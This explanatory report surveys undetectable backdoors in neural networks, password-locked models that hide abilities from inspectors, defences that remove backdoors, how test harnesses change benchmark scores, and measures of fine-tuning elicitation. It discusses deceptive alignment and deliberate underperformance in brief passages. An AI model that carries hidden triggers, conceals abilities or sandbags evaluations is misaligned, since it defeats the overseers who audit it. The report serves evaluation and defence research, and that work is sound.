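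The secret here is a way to change any input greatly while hardly changing the output. Honest networks of this type also contain pairs of very different inputs with almost the same output, but no efficient procedure can find them if lattice problems are hard. The planter can produce such pairs because of how they built the network. Someone with unlimited computing power could find pairs in either kind of network by exhaustive search, but would learn almost nothing about whether anyone had planted the secret.

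| Result | Models covered | What the examiner has | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, first theorem | Any training procedure | Inputs and outputs | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random Fourier features | One hidden layer | Weights and training data | Lattice problems are hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU | One hidden layer | Weights and training data | Planted cliques are hard to detect |
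| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network, if honest suppliers also obfuscate | Weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Weights and unlimited computing power | None for undetectability, hard lattice problems to stop others using the secret |

### Is it easier to recognise a trigger when it arrives?

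*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post on LessWrong, points out that checking a particular input at run time may be feasible even where checking the whole model is not. A bank, for example, might not need to know whether its model has a backdoor if it can spot an altered application when it arrives.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of check as a game involving a class of functions with yes-or-no outputs, such as all decision trees below a certain size.

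1. The attacker chooses a function *f* from the class and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks an input *x*\* from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function *f*\* from the class. It must give the opposite answer to *f* on *x*\*, but may differ from *f* on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets *f* with an ordinary random input or *f*\* with the trigger. The defender, who sees the function's full description, has to say which.

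The trigger has to be random, and the attacker has to choose *f* before seeing the trigger. Otherwise, the attacker could start with a function that already had an exception at *x*\* and create *f*\* by removing that exception. The defender could not then tell the original from the altered version.

#### Without limits on computing power

The answer depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the functions can label in every possible way. For example, consider the class of rules that approve a loan if the applicant's income is above some threshold. For any one applicant, some rules approve the loan and others refuse it, but no rule approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer, so the VC dimension is 1.

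Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible defender's chance of error is, up to a constant factor, the VC dimension multiplied by ε, until it reaches the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The VC dimension also determines how many examples someone needs to learn a function from the class, so in this sense defending is as hard as learning when computing power is unlimited.

The proof uses learning as the defence. The defender collects the suspect function's answers on a random sample of inputs, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the answer on the input being checked. The defender repeats this with many separate samples and flags the input if the majority prediction differs from the suspect function's answer.

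Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000, ε is one in a million, and each sample has 200,000 inputs. A sample then has less than a 20 per cent chance of containing any input where the attacker changed the answer. If it contains none, the function is learned entirely from honest answers and is wrong at most 0.5 per cent of the time. With enough votes, the defender's overall chance of error is provably at most about 1.5 per cent.

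#### With limits on computing power

The learning method in that proof takes exponential time. If a class has an efficient learning method, the defender can use that instead, so any efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. Christiano and colleagues show that the reverse is false by constructing a class of random-looking functions that an efficient defender can protect but no efficient method can learn. Any two of these functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot replace the original with another from the class that agrees with it almost everywhere.

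That example is artificial, and its proof assumes that every program has access to a shared random function. Christiano and colleagues have not found a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. They did find that defending is faster than learning for a natural class, decision trees with inputs chosen uniformly at random. A decision tree runs the input through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches an answer, called a leaf, and the defender only has to count the questions.

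Suppose the trees have up to 1,000 leaves and ε is one in a billion. The original and altered trees give opposite answers on the trigger, and therefore on every input that reaches the same leaves as the trigger in both trees. If those leaves are *a* and *b* questions deep, these inputs make up at least 2<sup>−(*a*+*b*)</sup> of the total. For this share to be below one in a billion, *a* + *b* must be at least 30, so one of the leaves must be at least 15 questions deep. In an honest tree, a random input reaches a leaf that deep at most 1,000/2<sup>15</sup>, or about 3 per cent, of the time. A defender who raises the alarm when an input reaches a leaf at least 15 questions deep is therefore right at least about 97 per cent of the time, after running the tree once.

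Efficient defenders fail for classes rich enough to support obfuscation. Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing when the class contains all polynomial-size circuits. This holds even if the attacker changes the answer on just one of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> inputs. The VC dimension of this class is at most polynomial in *n*, so a defender with unlimited computing power would almost always win the same game.

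The efficient defender loses even when it has the trigger, partly because a single yes-or-no answer doesn't show whether it is correct. But someone who had the string that unlocks the French model could compare its translations with and without the string.

### Why inspection cannot certify that an ability is absent

Suppose there are two kinds of French model. A weak model translates about 60 of the 200 test words whatever the prompt. A locked model also translates about 60 without the key, but translates 180 with it. Suppose also that no efficient white-box examiner without the key can tell them apart. (None of the theorems above proves this for translation models, and real password-locked models do not meet the condition.) An inspector wants to issue certificates saying that a model cannot translate French well.

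1. The inspector may use thousands of prompts, probes on the activations, fine-tuning, or all of them. Together they form a single procedure that takes in a model and ends with a certificate or a refusal. If the procedure is efficient, it is an efficient distinguisher.
2. Because the two kinds are indistinguishable, the procedure must certify almost the same share of each. The difference is negligible.
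3. A useful procedure certifies most models that really lack the ability, say 95 per cent of the weak ones. It then also certifies about 95 per cent of the locked ones.
4. To avoid giving certificates to locked models, the inspector would have to refuse nearly all the weak models too.

If one model in a hundred was locked before the inspection, about one in a hundred of the certified models will be locked, so the certificate provides almost no evidence about whether a model is locked. More tests don't help unless they take more than polynomial time or use information from outside the model, such as the key or a reliable record of how the supplier made it.

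The same argument applies to attempts to extract the ability. If fine-tuning on fifty word pairs raised the locked models' scores to 175 but the weak models' scores only to 65, an examiner could use those scores to tell the two kinds apart. An indistinguishable locked model would therefore have to respond to fine-tuning just as a weak one does, which the models that Greenblatt and colleagues trained do not do.

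Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any neural network has a version with the same outputs, one extra layer and a similar size that gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot change. But a white-box examiner could try a few training steps and would notice if the weights didn't change. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open how far a backdoor can both survive such training and remain undetectable to a white-box examiner.

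The argument also requires that only one kind of model has the ability, which indistinguishability alone does not guarantee. Bogdanov and colleagues report that, for the 2022 backdoor based on lattice problems, someone without the key can efficiently find altered inputs that work better than the planted ones. An examiner still cannot tell whether the supplier planted a key, but this does not show that an ability is hidden, because the key gives its holder no power that others lack.

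None of this weakens a positive finding, such as 180 correct translations.

### What the theorems leave open about real models

Every undetectable backdoor above was planted deliberately by someone who controlled more than the model's training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can only label training examples according to a secret rule for which inputs are triggers. If training on those examples installs the rule in the model, then the training procedure can learn the rule from examples. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples can run the same procedure to reconstruct the rule. An attacker cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn.

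Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two kinds of rule that depended on a secret key. With the easy kind, the attacker's success at installing the rule and the defender's success at reconstructing it rose together. With rules based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

Kaneko's theorem does not address whether an examiner can detect a backdoor or trigger it without examples. Anyone with a few prompts marked as containing the French model's string could identify the string from them, but the auditor's task is difficult because they have no such prompts.

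In ordinary training, nobody deliberately plants a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when there are signs that it is in training and to behave differently otherwise. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like the obfuscated circuits in their proof, and find it much more plausible that a trained network could be hard to understand in an informal sense, as researchers who try to reverse-engineer networks already know. The developer would also have the training data and a record of the training process, which the defender in their game does not have.

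Their positive results don't directly apply to deceptive alignment either. The defender in the game benefits from the random choice of trigger, whereas in deceptive alignment the model's architecture and training data would determine which inputs set off the behaviour. A defence that learns a replacement function might learn the same deceptive behaviour, since learning produced it originally. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about defences that look at how a model computes its answer, as the question-counting defence does for decision trees.

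Whether a backdoor is undetectable also depends on what the examiner expects an honest model to look like. The theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues assumes that honest suppliers obfuscate their networks. It doesn't cover a customer who refuses obfuscated networks, because the backdoored network would then differ visibly from what the customer ordered. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to pretrained image classifiers, relative to a reference distribution of clean models that the paper itself defines.

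Most of these results concern classifiers, where the key changes a classification. To hide a skill such as translating or programming, a model would have to produce many correct outputs with the key while showing no usable sign of them without it. Nobody has shown that ordinary training gives a large language model a skill hidden this way, and the theorems don't provide the probability that a particular model has one.

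### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer who cannot detect a backdoor in a model may still be able to destroy it. This is like washing your hands without first checking for germs, a comparison from Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors.

One method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to an input many times and takes the model's most common answer. Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Lecture 17*, notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, give the standard guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common answer appears with probability *p*, that answer stays the same for all inputs within a distance

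*R* = σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ at 0.5 and *p* at 0.9, *R* is about 0.64. With *p* close to one half, it is close to zero.

This neutralises a backdoor if the key holder can only make changes smaller than *R* and the model is mostly right near the original input. Someone planting a backdoor who knows about the defence can use larger changes or corrupt the model's answers everywhere near a chosen input. Adding more noise increases the protected distance up to a point but also makes the model less accurate.

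*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses structure in the task instead. It starts from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. A user who needs 27 + 45 can pick a random number, say 60, and ask for three other results: 27 + 60 = 87, 45 − 60 = 85 (modulo 100), and 87 + 85 = 72 (modulo 100). If all three are right, the final answer is right even if the program would have failed on 27 + 45. The user repeats this with different random numbers and takes the most common answer, without finding out which inputs were faulty.

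The 2024 paper proves similar results for models whose correct answers follow a simple enough pattern.

For quantities that are close to a linear function of the input, the defender picks random points on a line through the input of interest, queries the model at those points, and extrapolates. Each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input. The supplier could not have corrupted many such points without making the model noticeably inaccurate, and taking the median over several lines keeps the few corrupted answers from distorting the result. The number of queries does not depend on the size of the input, whereas learning the function from scratch would take more examples as the input grew.

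However, extrapolation magnifies errors. In the basic theorem, if an input has *n* numbers, the supplied model must be 20*n* times as accurate on most inputs as the defender wants the corrected answer to be. With 100 numbers, a corrected answer within 1 unit requires a model that is usually correct to within 0.0005. The paper improves on this when the errors in the true data are random instead of malicious, and includes a similar theorem for polynomials.

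Another theorem covers yes-or-no tasks that depend mainly on a few simple patterns in the input, including those that small decision trees can solve. For these tasks, the defender produces an entire clean model. This model would be almost the same whichever accurate model the supplier had sent, so the supplier's key cannot work on it. The defender only has to assume that the supplied model is accurate, and can check this with a modest number of trusted examples.

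The defender must know what kind of pattern the correct answers follow. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method of this kind can work for every possible task. Linear functions and small decision trees are much simpler than language. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has structure that would allow the same method, so none of these theorems provides a way to clean a chatbot.

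Customers can also try to prevent planting. Alam and Saalmann describe schemes in which a trusted party supplies the random numbers for training and the supplier proves cryptographically that it followed the agreed procedure. Controlling the random numbers matters because the supplier in the 2022 white-box theorems cheats only in choosing them. For large models, such proofs still take too much computation to be practical. They also cannot show that the training data were honest, so a supplier could follow the procedure exactly on data chosen to teach the model a secret rule. However, Kaneko's theorem limits how well labels alone can hide such a rule from someone who has examples of it.

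## How much do test results change with the tester's effort?

Testers can get very different scores from the same model, even when nobody has tampered with it. Some of the widest gaps come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and a list of legal moves, and must work out the rules and the goal by playing. A score of 100 per cent means finishing every level in no more moves than a typical person needs.

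Which model is better at ARC Prize's games depends on the test setup. ARC Prize's *Results*, which has one score per model and doesn't name the setup, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100 per cent in November 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra's score came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and that Astra got 70.3 per cent on the standard setup. Fable 5.2 led on the standard setup with 81.2 per cent.

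### What the two setups change

ARC Prize calls the software around a model a harness, another word for a scaffold. In the Standard harness, every company's model gets the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. When a conversation gets long, this harness uses compaction, which replaces the older parts with a summary.

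ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for an earlier version of Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, with the cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
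| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent with reasoning turned off. That is 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort, and the adapter run cost less.

OpenAI had already found out why memory matters so much on ARC-AGI-3. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent, and examined 160 records of their play. This prompted OpenAI to examine how its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was failing. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game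 again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped history with summaries. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

The two settings help in different ways. A model that has lost its reasoning but can still see every move could work out the plan again if it had enough time. A model that has lost the moves may have no way to recover them. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) separates these cases mathematically. If two situations look identical to a system, it will treat them identically. When the two are equally common and call for opposite answers, the system can't be right more than half the time, however long it thinks. Suppose a door in one of these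 games opens only for a player who picked up a key forty moves ago, and the screen doesn't show the key. Once the harness has dropped that move, the model can't work out whether to try the door by reasoning more.

### When more reasoning makes the score worse

In the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5 per cent with low reasoning effort and 35.2 per cent with none. A small open model shows a stronger version of this effect. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an experiment with Qwen3.5-0.8B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With its "thinking" mode on, Qwen scored 7.9 per cent, and on 93 per cent of the problems it repeated itself until it hit a limit of 32,768 tokens. After GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016 per cent of Qwen's weights, the score rose to 48.1 per cent.

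Without any edit, Qwen scores 44 to 52 per cent in mathematics with thinking mode off, its default setting. A tiny edit raised its score sixfold in thinking mode, mostly by stopping it from getting stuck in loops. Similar edits to Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, raised its score from 6.8 per cent to 7.7 at most. A tester who tried only thinking mode would have badly underrated Qwen, while using far more computing power than a tester who left the default alone.

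### What a thousand attempts are worth

If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts will include at least one success about 63 per cent of the time, and 1,000 attempts will do so over 99.99 per cent of the time.

This assumes that every question has the same 1 per cent chance. Benchmarks usually report an average over many questions, and very different models can have the same average.

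| How the 1 per cent average arises | Solved within 100 attempts | Solved within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every question has a 1 per cent chance | 63% | Over 99.99% |
| Half have a 2 per cent chance, half have none | 43% | 50% |
| One in 100 always succeeds, the rest never do | 1% | 1% |

A tester who knows only the average can't predict what repeated sampling will do. It takes several attempts at each question to find out.

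Sampling also depends on recognising a correct answer. Suppose a model is right on 1 per cent of attempts, and the tester submits the first answer that an automatic checker accepts. If the checker accepts every right answer and 1 per cent of wrong ones, each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of being right and accepted, and a 0.99 per cent chance of being wrong and accepted. The submitted answer is therefore right only about half the time. With a thousand attempts, the checker will almost certainly accept something, but the accepted answer is no more likely to be right. If the checker accepted only 1 in 1,000 wrong answers, the submitted answer would be right 91 per cent of the time.

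Without a checker, a tester can take the most common answer. That works if the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one. If a model is right 20 per cent of the time and its mistakes are scattered over hundreds of different answers, the right answer will usually be the most common. If the model is right only 1 per cent of the time, some wrong answer will probably come up more often.

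Some tasks allow only a few attempts. If an account locks after five wrong passwords, an intruder with a 1 per cent chance per guess has about a 5 per cent chance of getting in.

### Harnesses built for the task

A more elaborate harness can raise the score much further than the two memory settings did. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe their harness, Schema, in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and uses the program to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public games with Schema. The same model had scored 13.3 per cent in the official harness and 38.3 per cent with the two memory settings.

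Part of Schema's score comes from reruns. Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80, with more reasoning, and kept the higher score. If a model were equally likely to score 60 or 90 on a game, its average would be 75, but this rule would raise it to 82.5 even if the extra reasoning didn't help. Applying the rule also requires seeing the scores, which a model playing the games cannot do. Still, it would take a lot of luck to explain a rise from 38 to 95, so most of the gain is probably real.

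Anyone can play the public games, so a designer can fit a harness to them. According to the company Noqta, ARC Prize found that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on one game and 0 per cent on another with a harness engineered for particular public games. Much of the ability then comes from the person who wrote the harness, as it does with the prompt that contains the French–English dictionary. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, accepts general settings that every customer can use but rules out harnesses made specially to solve the benchmark.

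Models can also build tools for themselves. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run code during a maze game, the model wrote a navigation program, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what it saw. The people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the performance of the model and its tools together.

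Extra tools and information don't always help someone with a fixed budget. Liu gives an example with two random bits, where the answer is their XOR. A system that sees one bit can only guess, and is right half the time. An upgraded system that sees both bits could always be right, but if the only rule it can run within its budget gives the opposite of XOR, it will always be wrong. The example is artificial, but a real model can also use up all its tokens learning to use a tool.

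### Wording, luck and skill

In 2025 work cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the ranking of the best models on tests of mathematical reasoning could change with the prompt format, the sampling settings, the random seed, and even the hardware.

Some of that variation is luck, which a hard-working tester can mistake for skill. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly, and a tester tries 20 equally good prompts. The scores will vary with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, and the highest of the 20 will average about 57 per cent. The tester might then report that better wording added 7 points. Testing the winning prompt on 200 new questions would bring the score back to about 50 per cent.

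There are fewer measurements of what skilled users get from a model outside benchmarks. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wants. He writes that it is most useful to people who know how to draw out its intelligence, and that most user feedback was negative. This is one writer's impression, but it is consistent with a model that performs very well for some testers and disappointingly for others.

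### Does the score belong to the model or the system?

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The Next Web responded with an article titled *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Results for the previous model show why that headline is overstated.

| Model | Official or Standard harness | With retained reasoning and compaction |
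|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The comparison is rough, because Sol's scores are for the public games and Astra's are for a set that ARC Prize keeps partly private. But Sol scored only 38.3 per cent with much the same settings, which suggests that the harness alone did not produce the 99.9 per cent.

The lowest and highest scores in the table differ by 86.6 points, and there is no single correct way to divide that difference between the model and the settings. Changing the model first adds 49.4 points, and then changing the settings adds 37.2. In the reverse order, the settings add 25 points and the model adds 61.6. The better model makes more use of its memory, so some of the gain comes from combining the two changes.

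OpenAI wants evaluators to use the settings that its own products use. According to the technology news site The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one approach for every provider so that comparisons are fair. Both positions are reasonable because the two scores serve different purposes. The Standard harness suits a researcher who wants to know which model performs better with the same sparse interface. The adapter score is more useful to a customer considering Astra, since it is closer to the product. The standard interface is also an odd match for the human baseline in one respect, because it discards the model's reasoning after every move, while people can remember theirs.

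ARC Prize now reports both scores with labels, which avoids comparisons between different harnesses. From its combined list, a reader might compare OpenAI's 7.78 per cent for GPT-5.6, from the Standard harness, with 99.95 per cent for GPT-6, from the adapter. In the Standard harness, GPT-6 scored 62.7 per cent.

According to Gringras and Salahshoor, the evaluation organisation METR showed in 2024 that elicitation made much more difference than the model version on certain tasks for AI agents. On ARC-AGI-3, which matters more depends on how far the tester goes. Replacing Sol with Astra made more difference than the two memory settings, but Schema raised Sol's score by 82 points without changing the model. Gringras and Salahshoor also write that the UK's AI Security Institute treats any one benchmark result as a snapshot and looks at the trend across models and elicitation methods.

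### Academic papers test weaker models with unclear settings

*Frontier Lag*, the audit by Gringras and Salahshoor, also measured how far the models in academic papers lagged behind the best ones available. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best public model at the time of the test, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The lag was growing by about 4 points a year.

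The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4 per cent of the full-text papers included test dates, and the audit used estimates for the rest. Among 746 papers with a test date and a model scored on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, a third of the headline figure. Researchers who report test dates may also choose their models more carefully, so the true gap for the other papers could be higher.

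About a fifth of full-text articles on models with a reasoning mode disclosed whether it was on, but only 2.2 per cent of abstracts did. The odds that an abstract drew a conclusion about AI in general rose by about 23 per cent with each year of publication.

Gringras and Salahshoor also apply their rough estimates of shortfalls to a published score of 80.8 per cent on a software benchmark. For example, they estimate that a model keeps 53 per cent of its performance with a weaker scaffold and 69 per cent with fewer tools. Multiplied together, all the estimates leave about 12 per cent of the original capability. But several of the steps also switch to an older model, so they don't isolate the tester's effort. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge this and propose a 13-item checklist so that future papers at least record their settings.

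### Why a score is a lower bound

A better-equipped extractor can always reuse a weaker one's procedure, so a test score is a lower bound on what the stronger extractor could get. This holds only if the grading is sound, the answers weren't in the training data, and the tester didn't simply report the luckiest of many runs. It is not a lower bound for everyone, since a customer with less skill may get less. (A model that deliberately underperforms widens the gap further, and fine-tuning can raise a score in ways that need separate treatment.)

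A string of failures puts only a weak upper limit on a model's chance of success. Suppose a model has a 0.3 per cent chance of success per attempt. An evaluator who makes 100 attempts has a 74 per cent chance of seeing only failures, while one who makes 1,000 has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. After 100 failures, the evaluator can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of success per attempt is below about 3 per cent.

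Testers sometimes look for a model's limit by adding effort until the score stops rising, but this can underestimate it. In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra gained 16.2 points from medium to high effort, 4.5 from the next step and 3.4 from the last, so a tester could reasonably have put its limit not far above 63 per cent. With the adapter, it scored 98.6 per cent at the same maximum effort. The Standard runs had varied only how much the model reasoned, not how much it could remember.

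## Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach one?

The auditor in the French example fine-tuned the password-locked model on fifty word pairs, and its score rose from 60 words out of 200 to 175. A model that never learned French could also start at 60, by getting words right that resemble English ones, and reach 175 after enough training on French text. The scores before and after training would be the same whether the training revealed an ability or taught one.

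None of the fifty words was on the test, so the fifty pairs could not have supplied the answers. A billion words of French could easily supply them all. Between these extremes, it helps to measure how much information the training adds.

### Counting the bits that training absorbs

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) presents a measure to help separate revealing an ability, which the paper calls elicitation, from teaching one. The measure uses the model's loss on each training answer just before the model trains on that answer.

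The method goes through the examples in order. For each question, the model assigns a probability to every possible answer. Its loss, measured in bits as for V-information, equals the length of the correct answer in an efficient code based on those probabilities. Training then updates the weights before the next question. Statisticians call this prequential coding, short for "predictive sequential".

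Let ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> be the loss on the *i*th answer, *n* the number of examples, and *L* the finished model's average loss on new examples from the same source. The excess description length is

EDL = (ℓ<sub>1</sub> + ℓ<sub>2</sub> + … + ℓ<sub>*n*</sub>) − *nL*

Further passes over the same examples can lower *L* but do not change the sum in brackets, which covers only the first pass.

Suppose the losses on four examples are 5, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and the final loss is 0.5. The losses add up to 7, and subtracting 4 × 0.5 leaves 5 bits. Another 996 examples at 0.5 bits each would add 498 bits to both the total and the amount subtracted, so the result would still be 5.

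Now suppose the loss falls steadily from 5 bits to 0.5 over 1,000 examples. The average loss is 2.75 bits, so the answers take about 2,750 bits in total. Subtracting 1,000 × 0.5 leaves about 2,250 bits. This model absorbed 450 times as much information as the first, although both started and finished with the same loss.

Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with a story about Alice and Bob. Alice wants Bob to have her fine-tuned model, but sending billions of weights would take too long. They have identical copies of the original model and the same training questions and instructions, but only Alice has the answers. She encodes the first answer using the model's predictions, and Bob decodes it with his copy. Both then train on it, so their copies stay identical, and they continue with the next answer.

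The sum in brackets is the length of everything Alice sends. The other term, *nL*, is the length she would need to send the same number of new answers using the finished model. EDL is the difference, which is the part of her message that went into making the model better at prediction.

#### When the measure can be negative

EDL is never negative on average if no training step is expected to make the model worse on new examples. Donoway and colleagues call this condition population monotonicity. When it holds, the model's expected loss before training on each example is at least as high as its expected loss after training ends, so on average each example adds zero or more to EDL.

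A learning rate that is too high or too many passes over a small dataset can break the condition. Suppose a model has a loss of 1 bit on each of ten examples in the first pass, then trains on them until it has memorised them and its loss on new examples has risen to 2 bits. Its EDL is 10 − 20 = −10 bits, because the training destroyed more useful structure than it added. A single measurement can also be slightly negative by chance.

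### What different kinds of learning look like

In one of several simplified cases that Donoway and colleagues work through, the answers are coin tosses. Each answer takes 1 bit to encode before training, and each new one still takes 1 bit afterwards, so EDL is zero however much the model is trained. Researchers can use this as a check by shuffling the answers in a real dataset, and Donoway and colleagues report that EDL then falls almost to zero.

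If a model can give several kinds of answer to a question, a single example can sometimes be enough to settle which kind it gives. For instance, the answer to "What is 2 + 2?" might be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", depending on what the person asking wants.

The same thing can happen with a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a learner considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and only one of them gives "yes" for a particular question. If the answer is yes, encoding it takes log<sub>2</sub> 1,024 = 10 bits, and the learner can rule out the other 1,023 rules. If the learner then makes no mistakes, EDL is 10 bits.

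Donoway and colleagues write that the mutual information between an answer and the rule can exceed the answer's own entropy. This is wrong because mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable. A surprising "yes" can carry 10 bits, but if the 1,024 rules are equally likely, "yes" is correct only once in 1,024 times, so the average answer carries far less.

Like V-information, EDL depends on an average, so it can hide a large improvement on a few important questions. If a model learns something that saves 3 bits on each medical word, and medical words make up 2 per cent of the test, the average saving is 0.06 bits per word.

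Learning many separate things produces a different pattern. Suppose a language has *K* grammar rules, each example illustrates one of them at random, and knowing a rule saves Δ bits. After *n* examples, the expected EDL is approximately

*K*Δ[1 − (1 + *n*/*K*)e<sup>−*n*/*K*</sup>]

With 100 rules and a saving of 4 bits, this comes to 0.19 bits per example after 10 examples, 1.19 after 179, and 0.40 after 1,000. Early on, most of the test still covers rules that weren't in the training examples, so what the model has learned helps only a little. Later, most examples repeat rules it has already learned.

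Donoway and colleagues use this pattern as a sign of teaching. EDL per example can rise before it falls when fine-tuning teaches an ability, but it falls from the start when fine-tuning reveals one. Learning the format of the answers can make this sign misleading. A model that quickly learns to begin every answer with "The answer is" absorbs some information unrelated to the ability, so they recommend scoring only the part that contains the answer.

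#### Experiments on models with known histories

Donoway and colleagues summarise experiments on arithmetic and reasoning tasks with models including Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion weights), Qwen2.5 (1.5 to 14 billion) and TinyStories-1B. In one experiment, they taught models to multiply using operator notation before measuring EDL on the target task. This earlier training changed the pattern from teaching to revealing and cut the information required by a factor of about 10 to 100. The result is strong evidence that EDL responds to prior knowledge, because the researchers controlled what the models had learned.

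*Bits That Count* (2026) reports similar patterns in reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. It finds that revealing an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance.

The experiments that Donoway and colleagues summarise also compared full fine-tuning with adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen model. For latent abilities, adapters did noticeably worse than full fine-tuning once EDL exceeded roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable weight. For new abilities, this limit was above 1 bit per weight. By these figures, an adapter would need roughly 50 to 500 weights to absorb the 5 bits in the first example above, and up to about 2,250 weights to absorb the 2,250 bits in the second. Why these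 limits exist is still an open question.

### How few parameters are enough?

Another way to measure how much fine-tuning a model needs is to train only a few of its weights, also called parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Pretraining is a model's first long stage of training on text. If the pretrained model scored 20 per cent and the fully fine-tuned one 80, for example, recovering half the gap would raise the score to 50.

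Recovering 95 per cent of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of weights. An S-shaped (logistic) curve fitted the relationship between the number of weights and the share of the gap recovered. The pattern held across task formats, subjects, model families and model sizes, and also in models trained to reason at length.

A hundred 16-bit weights can hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes. That is very little room to store a new skill, so the models probably already had most of what they needed. These experiments give upper limits on the number of weights needed, since a better choice of weights might work with fewer.

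#### Thirteen numbers

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model by training only 13 numbers. Each number sets the strength of a fixed pattern of changes spread across many weights, so together they can adjust much of the model, but only in 13 directions chosen in advance. The numbers take up 26 bytes when stored at 16 bits each.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. They compared reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers, with supervised training on worked solutions.

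| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Worked solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |
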